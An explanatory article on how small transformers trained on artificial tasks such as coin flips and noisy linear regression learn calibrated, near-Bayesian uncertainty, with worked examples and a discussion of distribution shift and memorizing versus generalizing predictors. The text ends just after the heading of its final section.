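# Artificial tasks for studying how transformers learn uncertainty

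## Uncertainty, calibration and why artificial tasks are used

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and outputs a probability for each symbol that might come next. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. If a transformer's probabilities are right, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the probabilities change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Nobody knows the correct probabilities for ordinary text, so researchers have trained small transformers on artificial data, such as simulated coin flips, for which a formula gives the correct probabilities, and compared the networks' output with the formula.

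### Predicting the next token

The symbols are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an illustrative model given the words "so long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the book, explains that the network first computes a score for every token (1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for these four). The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the total of all the exponentiated scores, which yields positive numbers that sum to 1.

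During training, the network receives existing text and incurs a log loss (also called cross-entropy) at every position. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. If the next word is "all", the loss is −log₂ 0.44 = 1.18 bits, and if it is "that", the loss is 3.64 bits. (Logarithms to base 2 give bits; natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.) Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to lower the average loss.

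Some loss is unavoidable when the outcome is random. The entropy of a distribution p, written H(p) = −Σ p log p, is the average log loss of a forecaster who states the true probabilities. For a fair coin it is 1 bit, and for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time it is 0.47 bits. A forecaster who states some other distribution q loses more than this on average, and the excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.9 when the coin is fair loses 0.15 bits on each head and 3.32 bits on each tail. The average is 1.74 bits, so the KL divergence is 0.74 bits. In general:

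expected log loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The KL divergence, −Σ p ln(q/p), is never negative. Because ln z ≤ z − 1, with equality only at z = 1, the sum Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when q = p, so a forecaster minimises expected log loss only by stating the true probabilities.

### Calibration and the base-rate forecaster

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies of events. For example, it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast of rain. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) defines this as E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v that the forecaster uses, where x is the information about a case, p(x) is the forecast, and y is the outcome (1 or 0). The most popular measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, is the average absolute difference between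 the two sides of this equation.

Calibrated forecasts are useful for making decisions. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and going without one in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9. Carrying it then minimizes expected loss whenever the probability of rain is at least 0.1. Gopalan and Hu point out that someone who has only a calibrated forecast should apply the same threshold to it, even if better forecasts are possible.

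Calibration is a weak requirement. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Two calibrated forecasters can also give 60% and 30% for the same day without contradiction, because each figure is the frequency of rain over a different set of days.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which calibration favours the worse forecaster. There are 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope, and 100 questions of the form "Will this cardinal become Pope?". A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster looks miscalibrated, because 20% of the front-runners win rather than 10%, and none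 of the others win rather than 0.5%. Log loss favours the informed forecaster, whose total over the 100 questions is 4.6 bits, compared with 8.1 for the first forecaster. The calibration figures are mostly noise, though, because they come from a single conclave.

The base-rate forecaster lacks sharpness, or refinement, which *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) relates to the amount of information in the predictions. Poor sharpness and poor calibration both raise the log loss. To find how much of that loss a better forecaster could have avoided, one must compare the forecast with the best possible one.

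### Two coins

Even the best possible probability doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. More data could remove epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a probability of 1/2, as for the coin, but a dictionary removes the uncertainty about the word.

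Two coins show exactly how ignorance differs from chance. A forecaster knows that the first coin is fair, so its probability of heads is 1/2. The second coin has an unknown probability of heads, θ, which was drawn once at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. This distribution of θ before any flips is the prior. The second coin's probability of heads on the first flip is also 1/2, because that is the average of θ under the prior. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the same pair to show that averaging over possible biases erases the difference between ignorance and chance. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge".

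Now suppose each coin lands heads once. The fair coin's probability of heads is still 1/2. For the unknown coin, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density, which is 1 everywhere, by the probability of the observed head, which is θ. Rescaling the product to integrate to 1 gives the posterior density 2θ. The probability of another head is the mean of this posterior, ∫ θ · 2θ dθ = 2/3. After h heads in n flips, the same calculation gives (h + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule.

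| | Fair coin | Unknown coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first flip | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads after one head | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Heads after ten heads in a row | 1/2 | 11/12 |
| Heads on both of the first two flips | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Aleatoric part of the first flip's entropy | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| Epistemic part of the first flip's entropy | 0 bits | 0.28 bits |

The last two rows come from a standard identity. The entropy of the next outcome equals the average entropy that would remain if θ were known, plus the mutual information between the outcome and θ. *Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) gives the identity with a network's weights in place of θ and uses the usual names, aleatoric for the first term and epistemic for the second. After one head from the unknown coin, the epistemic term falls from 0.28 to 0.20 bits, and it approaches zero as the number of flips grows.

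Meta-level uncertainty is information about one's own uncertainty, such as whether it comes from ignorance or from chance. The stated probability of 1/2 does not contain this information, but predictions about several flips at once do, as the row for two heads shows. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) argues on similar grounds that evaluators should score joint predictions. Joint predictions can also be used to reach second-order calibration, which means that a model's estimate of how far its probabilities may be from the true ones matches how far they are. A transformer handles the difference between the coins correctly if it outputs 1/2 for both and then, after a head, 1/2 for one and 2/3 for the other. This does not show that its internal state already marked the difference when it output the first 1/2, because a transformer can work out the second prediction afresh from the whole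 sequence.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how one describes the problem. Someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model of the situation. Whether more data reduces uncertainty also depends on the kind of data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of the usual data reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation of a different kind removes it. The experimenter settles both questions in advance by designing the coin task so that θ is unknown, each flip is random, and more flips give information about θ.

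### The log-loss theorem

A theorem about log loss explains why a network trained only on heads and tails would produce a probability such as 2/3. Suppose that each training sequence arises in two steps. First, a latent task θ, such as the coin's bias, comes from a prior P(θ) and stays the same for the whole sequence. Then the tokens come from P(· | θ). The network receives the tokens but never θ. Among all possible predictors, the one with the lowest expected log loss is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the probabilities of the next observation over latent tasks, weighted by the posterior.

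For the proof, let c be the tokens so far, y the next token, and q(y | c) the predictor's output. The loss depends only on c and y, so θ affects its expectation only through P, the overall distribution of sequences after averaging over tasks. For any fixed c, the formula for expected log loss gives

expected loss at this position = H(P(y | c)) + KL(P(y | c) ‖ q(y | c))

The entropy does not depend on q. The KL divergence is zero when q(y | c) = P(y | c) and positive otherwise. This holds for every c that can occur in training, so the total over all positions is smallest when q equals P throughout. By the rules of probability,

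P(y | c) = Σ P(θ | c) P(y | θ, c), summed over θ (an integral if θ is continuous),

and this is the posterior predictive distribution.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, made this argument for neural networks several years before the current work on transformers. They were studying meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one, and they credited the underlying result to information theory. They also explained it intuitively, saying that the training data have already passed through Bayes' rule. Coins that favour heads are over-represented among sequences that begin with a head, because they produce that first head more often. The second flip in those sequences is therefore a head two times in three, and a network can learn this frequency without explicitly calculating with priors. Aswadi, Ma and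 Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, named transformers trained this way after the same idea.

A Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest expected loss for a stated prior and noise model. It is calibrated on data from that prior, but so is a network that outputs 1/2 at every position of the unknown-coin task, since half of all flips are heads. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes the general point that a forecast that ignores the observation and a forecast from the true posterior are both calibrated. The two differ in expected log loss, which in the coin task is 1 bit per flip for the constant 1/2, whereas for the posterior predictive it is 0.92 bits on the second flip and approaches 0.72 bits as the sequence grows.

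Ortega and colleagues tested the coin case with an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. It had 20 memory cells and trained on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten flips long. Laplace's rule uses only the number of heads and the number of tails, so heads then tails should lead to the same state as tails then heads. When the researchers projected the memory states onto two dimensions, the states closely resembled the grid of counts that the theory predicts. The weights are fixed after training, so the network adapts to each coin through the input alone, which is in-context learning.

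### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem identifies the best predictor but doesn't show that any particular network becomes it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for this: some setting of the weights must represent the optimal solution (realizability), and training must find it (convergence). *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) adds that limited data can also prevent this. Transformers are known to depart from the best predictor. For example, Aswadi and colleagues describe transformers that trained on a finite pool of tasks but behaved as if the pool were unlimited, although knowledge of the pool would have given a lower loss.

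A network with a low average loss can also make large errors in rare contexts. If its loss is half a bit higher than it should be in a context that occurs one time in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.0005 bits. The training loss does not constrain the network's output in contexts that never occur in training, such as sequences longer than the training sequences. Ortega and colleagues note that accuracy on these longer sequences depends on how the particular network generalises.

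Distribution shift, a difference between test data and training data, is a separate problem that would affect even a perfect network. Suppose a network predicts the unknown coin optimally and is then tested only on coins that land heads 90% of the time. It will give heads a probability of 1/2 before the first flip and 2/3 after one head. Both probabilities are correct for the training prior but too low for the new coins. A test under distribution shift therefore has to state which prior defines the right answer. Otherwise, miscalibration could come from either poor inference or sound inference with an outdated prior.

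### Why ordinary text cannot settle the matter

Ordinary text provides no reference value for a model's predicted probabilities, because each passage shows which word came next but not how probable the alternatives were. Counting how often each word follows a given context does not help much, since most contexts longer than a few words occur only once. Gopalan and Hu point out that in any prediction problem where only outcomes are observed, a large loss does not by itself show whether the outcomes are inherently random or follow a deterministic rule too complex for the predictor.

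The other obstacle is that a model may be recalling text instead of inferring what comes next. "So long and thanks for" begins the title of Douglas Adams's novel *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish*. A language model that gives "all" a high probability may have stored the title in its weights during training (in-weight learning), or it may have inferred from the preceding words what sort of phrase was likely to follow. We can't tell which from the probability alone. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) avoids natural language for both reasons: there is no true posterior to check against, and large models are too entangled with their training data for anyone to separate inference from memorization.

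In an artificial task, researchers choose the prior and the noise, so they can compute the posterior predictive distribution at every position, often in closed form. They can then measure the KL divergence between the network's output and that distribution without estimating anything from outcomes. They can also generate as much fresh data as they need, or change one property of the data at a time.

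Giving each sequence a new latent task does not always rule out recall. The coin experiment of Ortega and colleagues used 100,000 training sequences, but only 1,024 sequences of ten flips exist, so the network could in principle have stored a table of answers. Agarwal and colleagues chose tasks that rule this out. In one, each sequence follows a random one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, and the network trains on 100,000 of them.

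Artificial tasks allow exact comparisons, but their results may not carry over to large language models. Genewein and colleagues observe that the largest models are trained on a rich mixture of sources that nobody can write down, and that limits on capacity, data and optimisation may keep these models from the Bayesian ideal. Success at predicting coin flips is evidence that a transformer can learn correct uncertainty from log loss alone, but whether a language model has done so for questions about medicine or history must be tested separately.

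### Uncertainty over tasks and uncertainty over weights

"Bayesian" has another common use in machine learning. In the log-loss theorem, the posterior is over the latent task behind one sequence, given the tokens so far. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights, given the training data, and it averages the predictions of many possible networks. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, explain that the exact version takes too much computation to use directly. Practitioners approximate it, for instance by training a handful of networks separately (an ensemble) and treating disagreement among them as a sign of ignorance.

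These experiments use ordinary transformers with a single set of weights, and Agarwal and colleagues state that they do not claim a posterior over weights. More flips in the input reduce uncertainty about the coin, whereas more training data reduce uncertainty about the weights.

Disagreement within an ensemble can also fail completely as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. If five networks have all learned the unknown-coin task perfectly, each outputs 1/2 before the first flip. Their outputs are identical, so the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero, even though the coin's bias is entirely unknown and the epistemic part of the entropy is 0.28 bits.

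Such measures also have problems on real data. Aldomà and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on a mixture in which 20% of the images were house numbers from another collection. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher for the unfamiliar images. It rose together with the aleatoric estimate, even though the two estimates are meant to measure different things. The images come with no correct value for either quantity, so the experiment could not show how far each estimate was from the truth.

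## Linear regression with unknown noise: predicting a mean and an error bar

In linear regression, an output y is a weighted sum of several input numbers, and the problem is to work out the weights from examples. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) used this problem to test transformers in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. For each sequence, they drew a new list of 20 weights, w, and a series of inputs x, each also a list of 20 numbers. Every number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The output for each input was the weighted sum w·x, with no noise. The network received x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and had to predict y at each new x. The list of weights is the latent task here, as the coin's bias was in the coin experiments.

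Garg and colleagues trained the network from scratch on 500,000 batches of 64 artificial sequences. It had 9.5 million parameters and the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples, recovers all 20 weights exactly after 20 examples. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1. It could not have reached these errors by recalling weight lists from training, because Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among the 32 million lists used in training would leave an error of about 0.2.

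This network outputs a single number and trains on squared error, which is lowest at the mean of the posterior predictive distribution. Training therefore doesn't reward it for reporting how uncertain that mean is. In one test, Garg and colleagues chose the final input at right angles to all the earlier ones, so that the examples contained no information about the answer. The best guess was then 0, and the network's output was close to 0. But 0 would also be the right output if the examples had established that the answer was 0, so the output alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

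### Adding an error bar

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, gave the network a second output. Their sequences follow y = w·x + σε, where w has eight entries, ε is standard normal noise, and both w and the noise level σ are new for each sequence. At each x the network outputs a mean ŷ and a standard deviation σ̂, and it trains on the loss

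log σ̂ + (y − ŷ)²/2σ̂²

Apart from a constant, this is the log loss, in nats, of a forecaster who states a normal distribution with mean ŷ and standard deviation σ̂. The first term grows with σ̂, and the second grows when σ̂ is small compared with the error. Let V be the expected squared error of ŷ given the examples so far. The expected loss is log σ̂ + V/(2σ̂²), and its derivative with respect to σ̂ is (σ̂² − V)/σ̂³, so the best choice is σ̂² = V. With that choice, the loss is lowest when V is smallest, which happens when ŷ is the posterior mean. These results hold even though the true predictive distribution in this task isn't normal. It has heavier tails because the noise level is unknown, and the two outputs capture its mean and variance but not its shape.

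The optimal variance splits into two parts:

σ̂² = E[(w·x − ŷ)² | examples] + E[σ² | examples]

The first part is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the weights and shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. The second is the expected noise variance, which Liu and colleagues call aleatoric. It also changes with the examples, because the noise level has to be learned too, but it settles at the true σ² instead of zero.

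For example, suppose there is one weight with prior N(0, 1), the noise variance is known to be 1, and every x equals 1, so that each y is the weight plus noise. For normal distributions, Bayes' rule adds precisions (1 divided by the variance). The prior and each example contribute 1, so the posterior variance of the weight after n examples is 1/(1 + n). Adding the noise variance gives the variance of the next y, 1 + 1/(1 + n).

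| Examples seen | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part | Total variance | σ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.05 |

If the first three outputs are 2, 1 and 3, the correct prediction is the posterior mean, 6/4 = 1.5, with an error bar of 1.12. A network that ignored epistemic uncertainty and always output σ̂ = 1 would have an expected loss of 1 before the first example, compared with 0.85 for the correct σ̂. After nine examples, the same mistake raises the expected loss by only 0.002 nats. So most of the training signal for learning the epistemic part comes from the first few positions of each sequence.

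The network outputs only the total variance, so, as with the two coins, we can't tell from one output how much comes from noise and how much from uncertainty about the weight. A variance of 2 before any examples could also come from a weight known to be 0 and a noise variance of 2, but then the variance would still be 2 after three examples.

In the small case, the variance depends on the number of examples but not on their y values. When the noise is unknown, the variance also depends on the y values, because the network has to estimate the noise level from how far they scatter around the best linear fit.

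### Close to the optimum on familiar data

Liu and colleagues chose a prior for which the optimal ŷ and σ̂ have exact formulas. The precision 1/σ² follows a gamma distribution with mean 1, which puts 95% of noise levels between about 0.82 and 1.28. The weights have mean 1 and standard deviation σ, so they vary more in noisier sequences.

The networks trained on fixed pools of tasks, one with 4,096 tasks and another with 65,536. Each task was a pair of w and σ, with fresh inputs and noise every time it came up. Training ran for 200,000 batches of 64 sequences, so each task in the smaller pool appeared about 3,100 times. For testing, the researchers drew new tasks from the full prior.

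With both pools, the squared error of ŷ and the average σ̂ were close to those of the Bayes-optimal predictor. Errors can cancel out in an average, so Liu and colleagues also compared σ̂ with the optimal value for each sequence. The values were similar, and they matched more closely with the larger pool.

The match at early positions shows that the network's weights store the training distribution of tasks in some form. With fewer than eight examples, some set of eight regression weights fits every point perfectly, so the scatter around the best fit is zero and can't be used to estimate the noise. A good σ̂ at these positions has to draw on the training distribution instead.

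Liu and colleagues also proved a bound on how far a trained transformer's average loss can exceed that of the best transformer of the same design. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is of order √(min(S, T)/(nT)), where n is the number of training sequences, T is their length and S is the number of past examples the network can use at once. Quadrupling the number of training sequences halves the bound. Like the measured match, the bound concerns average loss on data from the training distribution.

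### Noise outside the training range

The researchers then tested the same networks on sequences with typical noise levels of 0.5, 2 and 4. The Bayes-optimal predictor still used its training prior, which was now wrong, but its σ̂ moved towards the correct level as examples accumulated, an effect statisticians call the washing out of the prior.

Under this prior, the estimate of the noise variance after n examples averages (40 + nσ²)/(38 + n), so the prior has about as much weight as 40 earlier observations with a variance near 1. If the true noise level is 4 (a variance of 16), the estimated variance averages 4.2 after 10 examples and 11.9 after 100, which correspond to noise levels of about 2.0 and 3.4. Even a perfect Bayesian with this prior would underestimate noise this high for a long time, so a transformer's estimates should be compared with this slowly rising curve rather than with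 the true noise level.

The transformers departed from that curve, more for larger shifts and less for the network with the larger pool. At a noise level of 4, the network trained on 4,096 tasks tended to output the same σ̂ as for familiar data. Liu and colleagues concluded that matching the Bayes-optimal predictor's loss on familiar data does not show that a transformer behaves like that predictor on unfamiliar data.

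The result depends partly on which prior defines "Bayes-optimal". Liu and colleagues' curve uses the full prior, but the networks were trained on only a finite pool of tasks drawn from it. Among 4,096 such draws, the largest noise level is typically about 1.6. A memorizing predictor, whose prior contains only those tasks, could never estimate the noise to be higher than that, however many examples it was given. Exact Bayesian inference over the pool would therefore fail to react at a noise level of 4, roughly as the small-pool network did. But this network did well on new tasks from the familiar range, where a pure memorizer would have struggled because few new tasks lie close to any of the 4,096.

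The shift is also extreme. Under the full prior, a noise level of 4 or more has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷, so no such sequence would occur in training. A statistician who learned that the new data were noisier could change the prior. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) observes that ordinary in-context learning offers no way to do this, because training on many tasks fixes the balance between prior and evidence.

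In another experiment, Liu and colleagues tracked how a network's response to a shift changed during training. In the training data, sequences with all-positive weights had noise levels of 0.1–0.3 or 0.5–0.7, and sequences with all-negative weights had levels of 0.3–0.5 or 0.7–0.9. At test time, the researchers swapped the pairing and checked whether σ̂ fell in the correct set of ranges. Accuracy on swapped sequences rose to about 80% in the first 20,000 training steps and later declined steadily, while accuracy on the original pairing stayed at its peak. In most of the errors, σ̂ fell in the ranges paired with those weights during training.

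Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to growing confidence in the training prior and count it as a loss of the ability to learn in context. But the decline is consistent with Bayesian inference. The training prior gives the swapped pairings a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this training distribution would make mostly the same errors, so the network was moving towards it as its accuracy fell. In the earlier test, the full prior was tiny but positive at a noise level of 4, so a Bayesian predictor using it would have adapted.

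### Inputs on a different scale

Changing the inputs is a cleaner test because the prior over weights stays correct. The posterior predictive distribution of y given x follows the same formula for large and small inputs, so a network that had learned the formula would still predict the correct distribution.

Garg and colleagues multiplied either the weights or the inputs by a constant and measured their network's error after 40 examples. The network lost a good deal of accuracy, while least squares still had an error of 0.

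| Multiplied by | Error, weights scaled | Error, inputs scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Changing the weights and rescaling the inputs have the same effect on the size of y. The network performed fairly well on weights that would have been rare in training, even though its prior was wrong for them, but badly on rescaled inputs, despite having the right prior.

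Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, explained a failure of this kind exactly in a simplified transformer with one layer and linear attention. They proved that training, from a suitable random starting point, leads this network to a particular formula. With one weight and a long prompt, it is approximately

ŷ = x · (average of xᵢyᵢ)/v

where v is the variance of the inputs in training, which the network has stored in its weights. Least squares instead divides by the average of xᵢ² in the current prompt. Since yᵢ = wxᵢ, the average of xᵢyᵢ is w times the average of xᵢ². On long prompts with familiar inputs, that average is close to v, and both methods give wx. If all the inputs double in size, the average becomes 4v. Least squares still gives the right answer, but the network's prediction is four times too large. In general, multiplying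 the inputs by c makes the prediction wrong by a factor of c².

Here two methods have nearly the same loss on familiar data but carry out different computations, and the difference is visible only on unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network does not implement least squares, even though its predictions look similar to those of least squares.

Larger transformers are less brittle. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-type networks on inputs with a fixed variance, and these tolerated moderate changes but failed when the variance was 4 or 9 times larger. Varying the input variance from sequence to sequence during training helped, although the networks still fell short of least squares at the largest scale. Liu and colleagues trained their two-output network in a similar way, drawing the variance of each input coordinate between 0 and 2 for every sequence. This reduced the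 errors in both ŷ and σ̂ in four tests with other input distributions, including one with a variance of 4 throughout.

### Prompts longer than those in training

Zhang and colleagues found that their GPT-2-type networks also failed when a prompt contained more examples than the training prompts, which had up to 40, 70 or 100. Prediction error rose sharply, although more examples should improve predictions. The researchers suspected the positional encodings, the vectors GPT-2 adds to its input to mark each token's place in the sequence. Training adjusts a position's vector only when a sequence reaches that position, so the vectors for later positions keep their random starting values.

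Liu and colleagues traced the problem to a software default. Several research groups had built their models with the GPT-2 module from Hugging Face's library, which adds positional encodings even if the researchers' code never mentions them. Liu and colleagues trained networks on prompts of up to 44 examples and tested them on up to 100. Beyond 44 examples, σ̂ became much less accurate in networks with the built-in encodings but stayed close to the Bayes-optimal value in networks without encodings. A third group of networks used encodings that started from a random position in each training sequence, so that the later encodings were also trained. These networks did much better at the later positions, although they had not been trained on prompts that long.

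Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, had also found that removing the positional encodings greatly improved predictions on prompts longer than those used in training and barely changed them on prompts of trained length. A transformer of this type can still infer order without the encodings, because each token has access only to the tokens before it. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) explains the failure mathematically for learned encodings. Beyond the trained length, the attention scores contain no learned information about position because the later encodings are untrained, whatever their size.

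The sharp rise in error was thus largely an artefact of the software, not a limit on what transformers can infer from examples. However, when Liu and colleagues trained on prompts of 45 to 100 examples, even the network without encodings did poorly on prompts with fewer than 20. This may be because the epistemic part of the variance is large only when there are few examples, and these networks never had to estimate it from so few during training.

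### Does near-optimal loss imply Bayesian inference?

Panwar and colleagues argue that large enough transformers perform Bayesian inference when they learn in context. Their evidence goes further than a comparison of losses. In their main experiment, each sequence had ten weights. The first was 3 in half of the sequences and −3 in the rest, and the others came from a standard normal distribution. The Bayes-optimal prediction is a weighted average:

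ŷ = β₁ŷ₁ + β₂ŷ₂

Here ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the posterior means given that the sequence belongs to the first or second group, and β₁ and β₂ are the posterior probabilities of those groups. Before any examples, the two possible values of the first weight average to 0. As examples arrive, the probability of the correct group approaches 1.

The transformer's errors were almost identical to those of this predictor at every prompt length. Panwar and colleagues also recovered the weights implied by the network's predictions. They gave it the same examples followed by 20 different test inputs, then solved the equations given by its outputs for w. These weights nearly matched the posterior mean at every prompt length. This is stronger evidence than a similar average error, since two predictors can have the same average error and still give different predictions for individual inputs. It also counts against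 the idea that the network first selects one group and then solves the regression for that group, because that would give different weights.

The order of the examples should not affect Bayesian predictions in these tasks, and shuffling the examples hardly changed the network's errors. The network also closely matched the posterior mean for some priors where it has no exact formula and the researchers had to estimate it by random sampling. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a similar match for a mixture of one linear and two nonlinear families of functions, with noise levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

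These results are about predicted means on familiar kinds of data. Panwar and colleagues trained on squared error, so their experiments could not show whether a network can estimate how uncertain its predictions are. Liu and colleagues tested this and found that the error bars are also close to optimal on familiar data. Up to this point, the two groups' findings agree.

Liu and colleagues list the work of Panwar and colleagues among the papers that wrongly conclude from near-optimal loss that a network performs Bayesian inference. The conclusion does not logically follow, but a small training gap does guarantee good behaviour under mild shifts. The gap between a network's output and the Bayes-optimal output is never negative, so if new data make no context more than k times as common as it was in training, the average gap can grow at most k-fold. For a noise level of 4, k is astronomically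 large, so the bound provides no useful guarantee. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) describes a more refined guarantee for another regression problem, which also covers only test distributions within a limited distance of the training prior.

The shift experiments show that this can happen. Liu and colleagues' networks did not follow the full-prior predictor when the noise changed, and Zhang and colleagues' one-layer network did not follow least squares when the inputs changed. But according to a summary in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), Reuter and colleagues trained transformers to output whole posterior distributions and found that they often stayed close to the Bayesian answer on shifted data.

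Liu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the transformer reaches its near-optimal loss on familiar data "via a different avenue" from the Bayes-optimal predictor, but their experiments do not establish this. A network could approximate the Bayesian calculation in a way that is accurate for noise levels near 1 but inaccurate at 4. Its failure at 4 would look the same as that of a network that did nothing Bayesian. Panwar and colleagues defend the related idea that when small transformers make predictions resembling a few steps of gradient descent, this may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that such networks can compute.

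More recent work tends to make the narrower claim. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the network approximates the mapping that Bayes' rule defines from examples to predictions, without explicitly running Bayes' rule. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) tests a trained network against the Bayes-optimal predictor without assuming that the two match. Comparing outputs cannot settle how a network arrives at its predictions, because more than one method of calculation could produce the same outputs on every possible input. Panwar and colleagues acknowledge that they treated transformers as black boxes, and they leave the internal mechanism to future work.

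## Training on a limited pool of tasks: recalling the pool or inferring afresh

Training data contain a limited number of tasks, no matter how many sequences they include. By the log-loss theorem, the best predictor for such data treats those tasks as the only possible ones, so it predicts poorly on any other task. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether transformers learn this narrow prior. Transformers trained on a small pool of tasks did, but those trained on a large enough pool behaved as if any task were possible, so they could solve new ones.

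### One pool, two predictors

Raventós and colleagues used linear regression with eight weights. They drew M lists of weights from a standard normal distribution and kept this pool fixed throughout training. Each training sequence contained up to 16 examples, generated from a random list in the pool with fresh inputs and fresh noise of variance σ² = 0.25. Like Garg and colleagues' network, theirs was trained on squared error and predicted a mean without an error bar.

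The memorizing predictor is Bayes-optimal when the prior contains only the pool. It starts with a probability of 1/M for each list. After the examples (x₁, y₁), ..., (xₙ, yₙ), its estimate of the weights is

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²/2σ²)

The better a list fits the examples, the more it counts. The generalizing predictor is Bayes-optimal when the prior is the whole normal distribution. Its estimate is

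ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs, y is the list of outputs and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the weights towards zero. It makes no use of the pool. With a single weight, the formula is Σxⱼyⱼ/(Σxⱼ² + σ²).

Suppose the pool contains two weights, +1 and −1, and the only example so far is x = 1, y = 0.5, again with a noise variance of 0.25. The prediction errors are 0.5 for +1 and 1.5 for −1, so their likelihoods are proportional to e^−0.5 and e^−4.5. The odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, in favour of +1. The memorizing posterior therefore gives +1 a probability of 0.982, and its mean is 0.964 and its variance is 1 − 0.964² = 0.07. For the generalizing predictor, the prior contributes a precision of 1 and the example contributes 1/0.25 = 4, so the posterior variance is 1/5 = 0.2 and the mean is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4.

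| Evidence (every x = 1) | Memorizing: mean, variance | Generalizing: mean, variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| One example, y = 0.5 | 0.96, 0.07 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| One example, y = 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.2 |
| Ten examples averaging 0.5 | 1.00, below 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.49, 0.02 |

Both predictors apply Bayes' rule correctly and start from a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, but how confident they become also depends on the prior's shape. The memorizing predictor isn't always more confident. An output of 0 fits weights of +1 and −1 equally well, so it leaves that predictor's posterior equal to its prior. The last row shows how the memorizing predictor can fail on a new task. If the true weight is 0.5, which is not in the pool, it becomes almost certain that the weight is 1, and further examples only increase that certainty.

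### The task-diversity threshold

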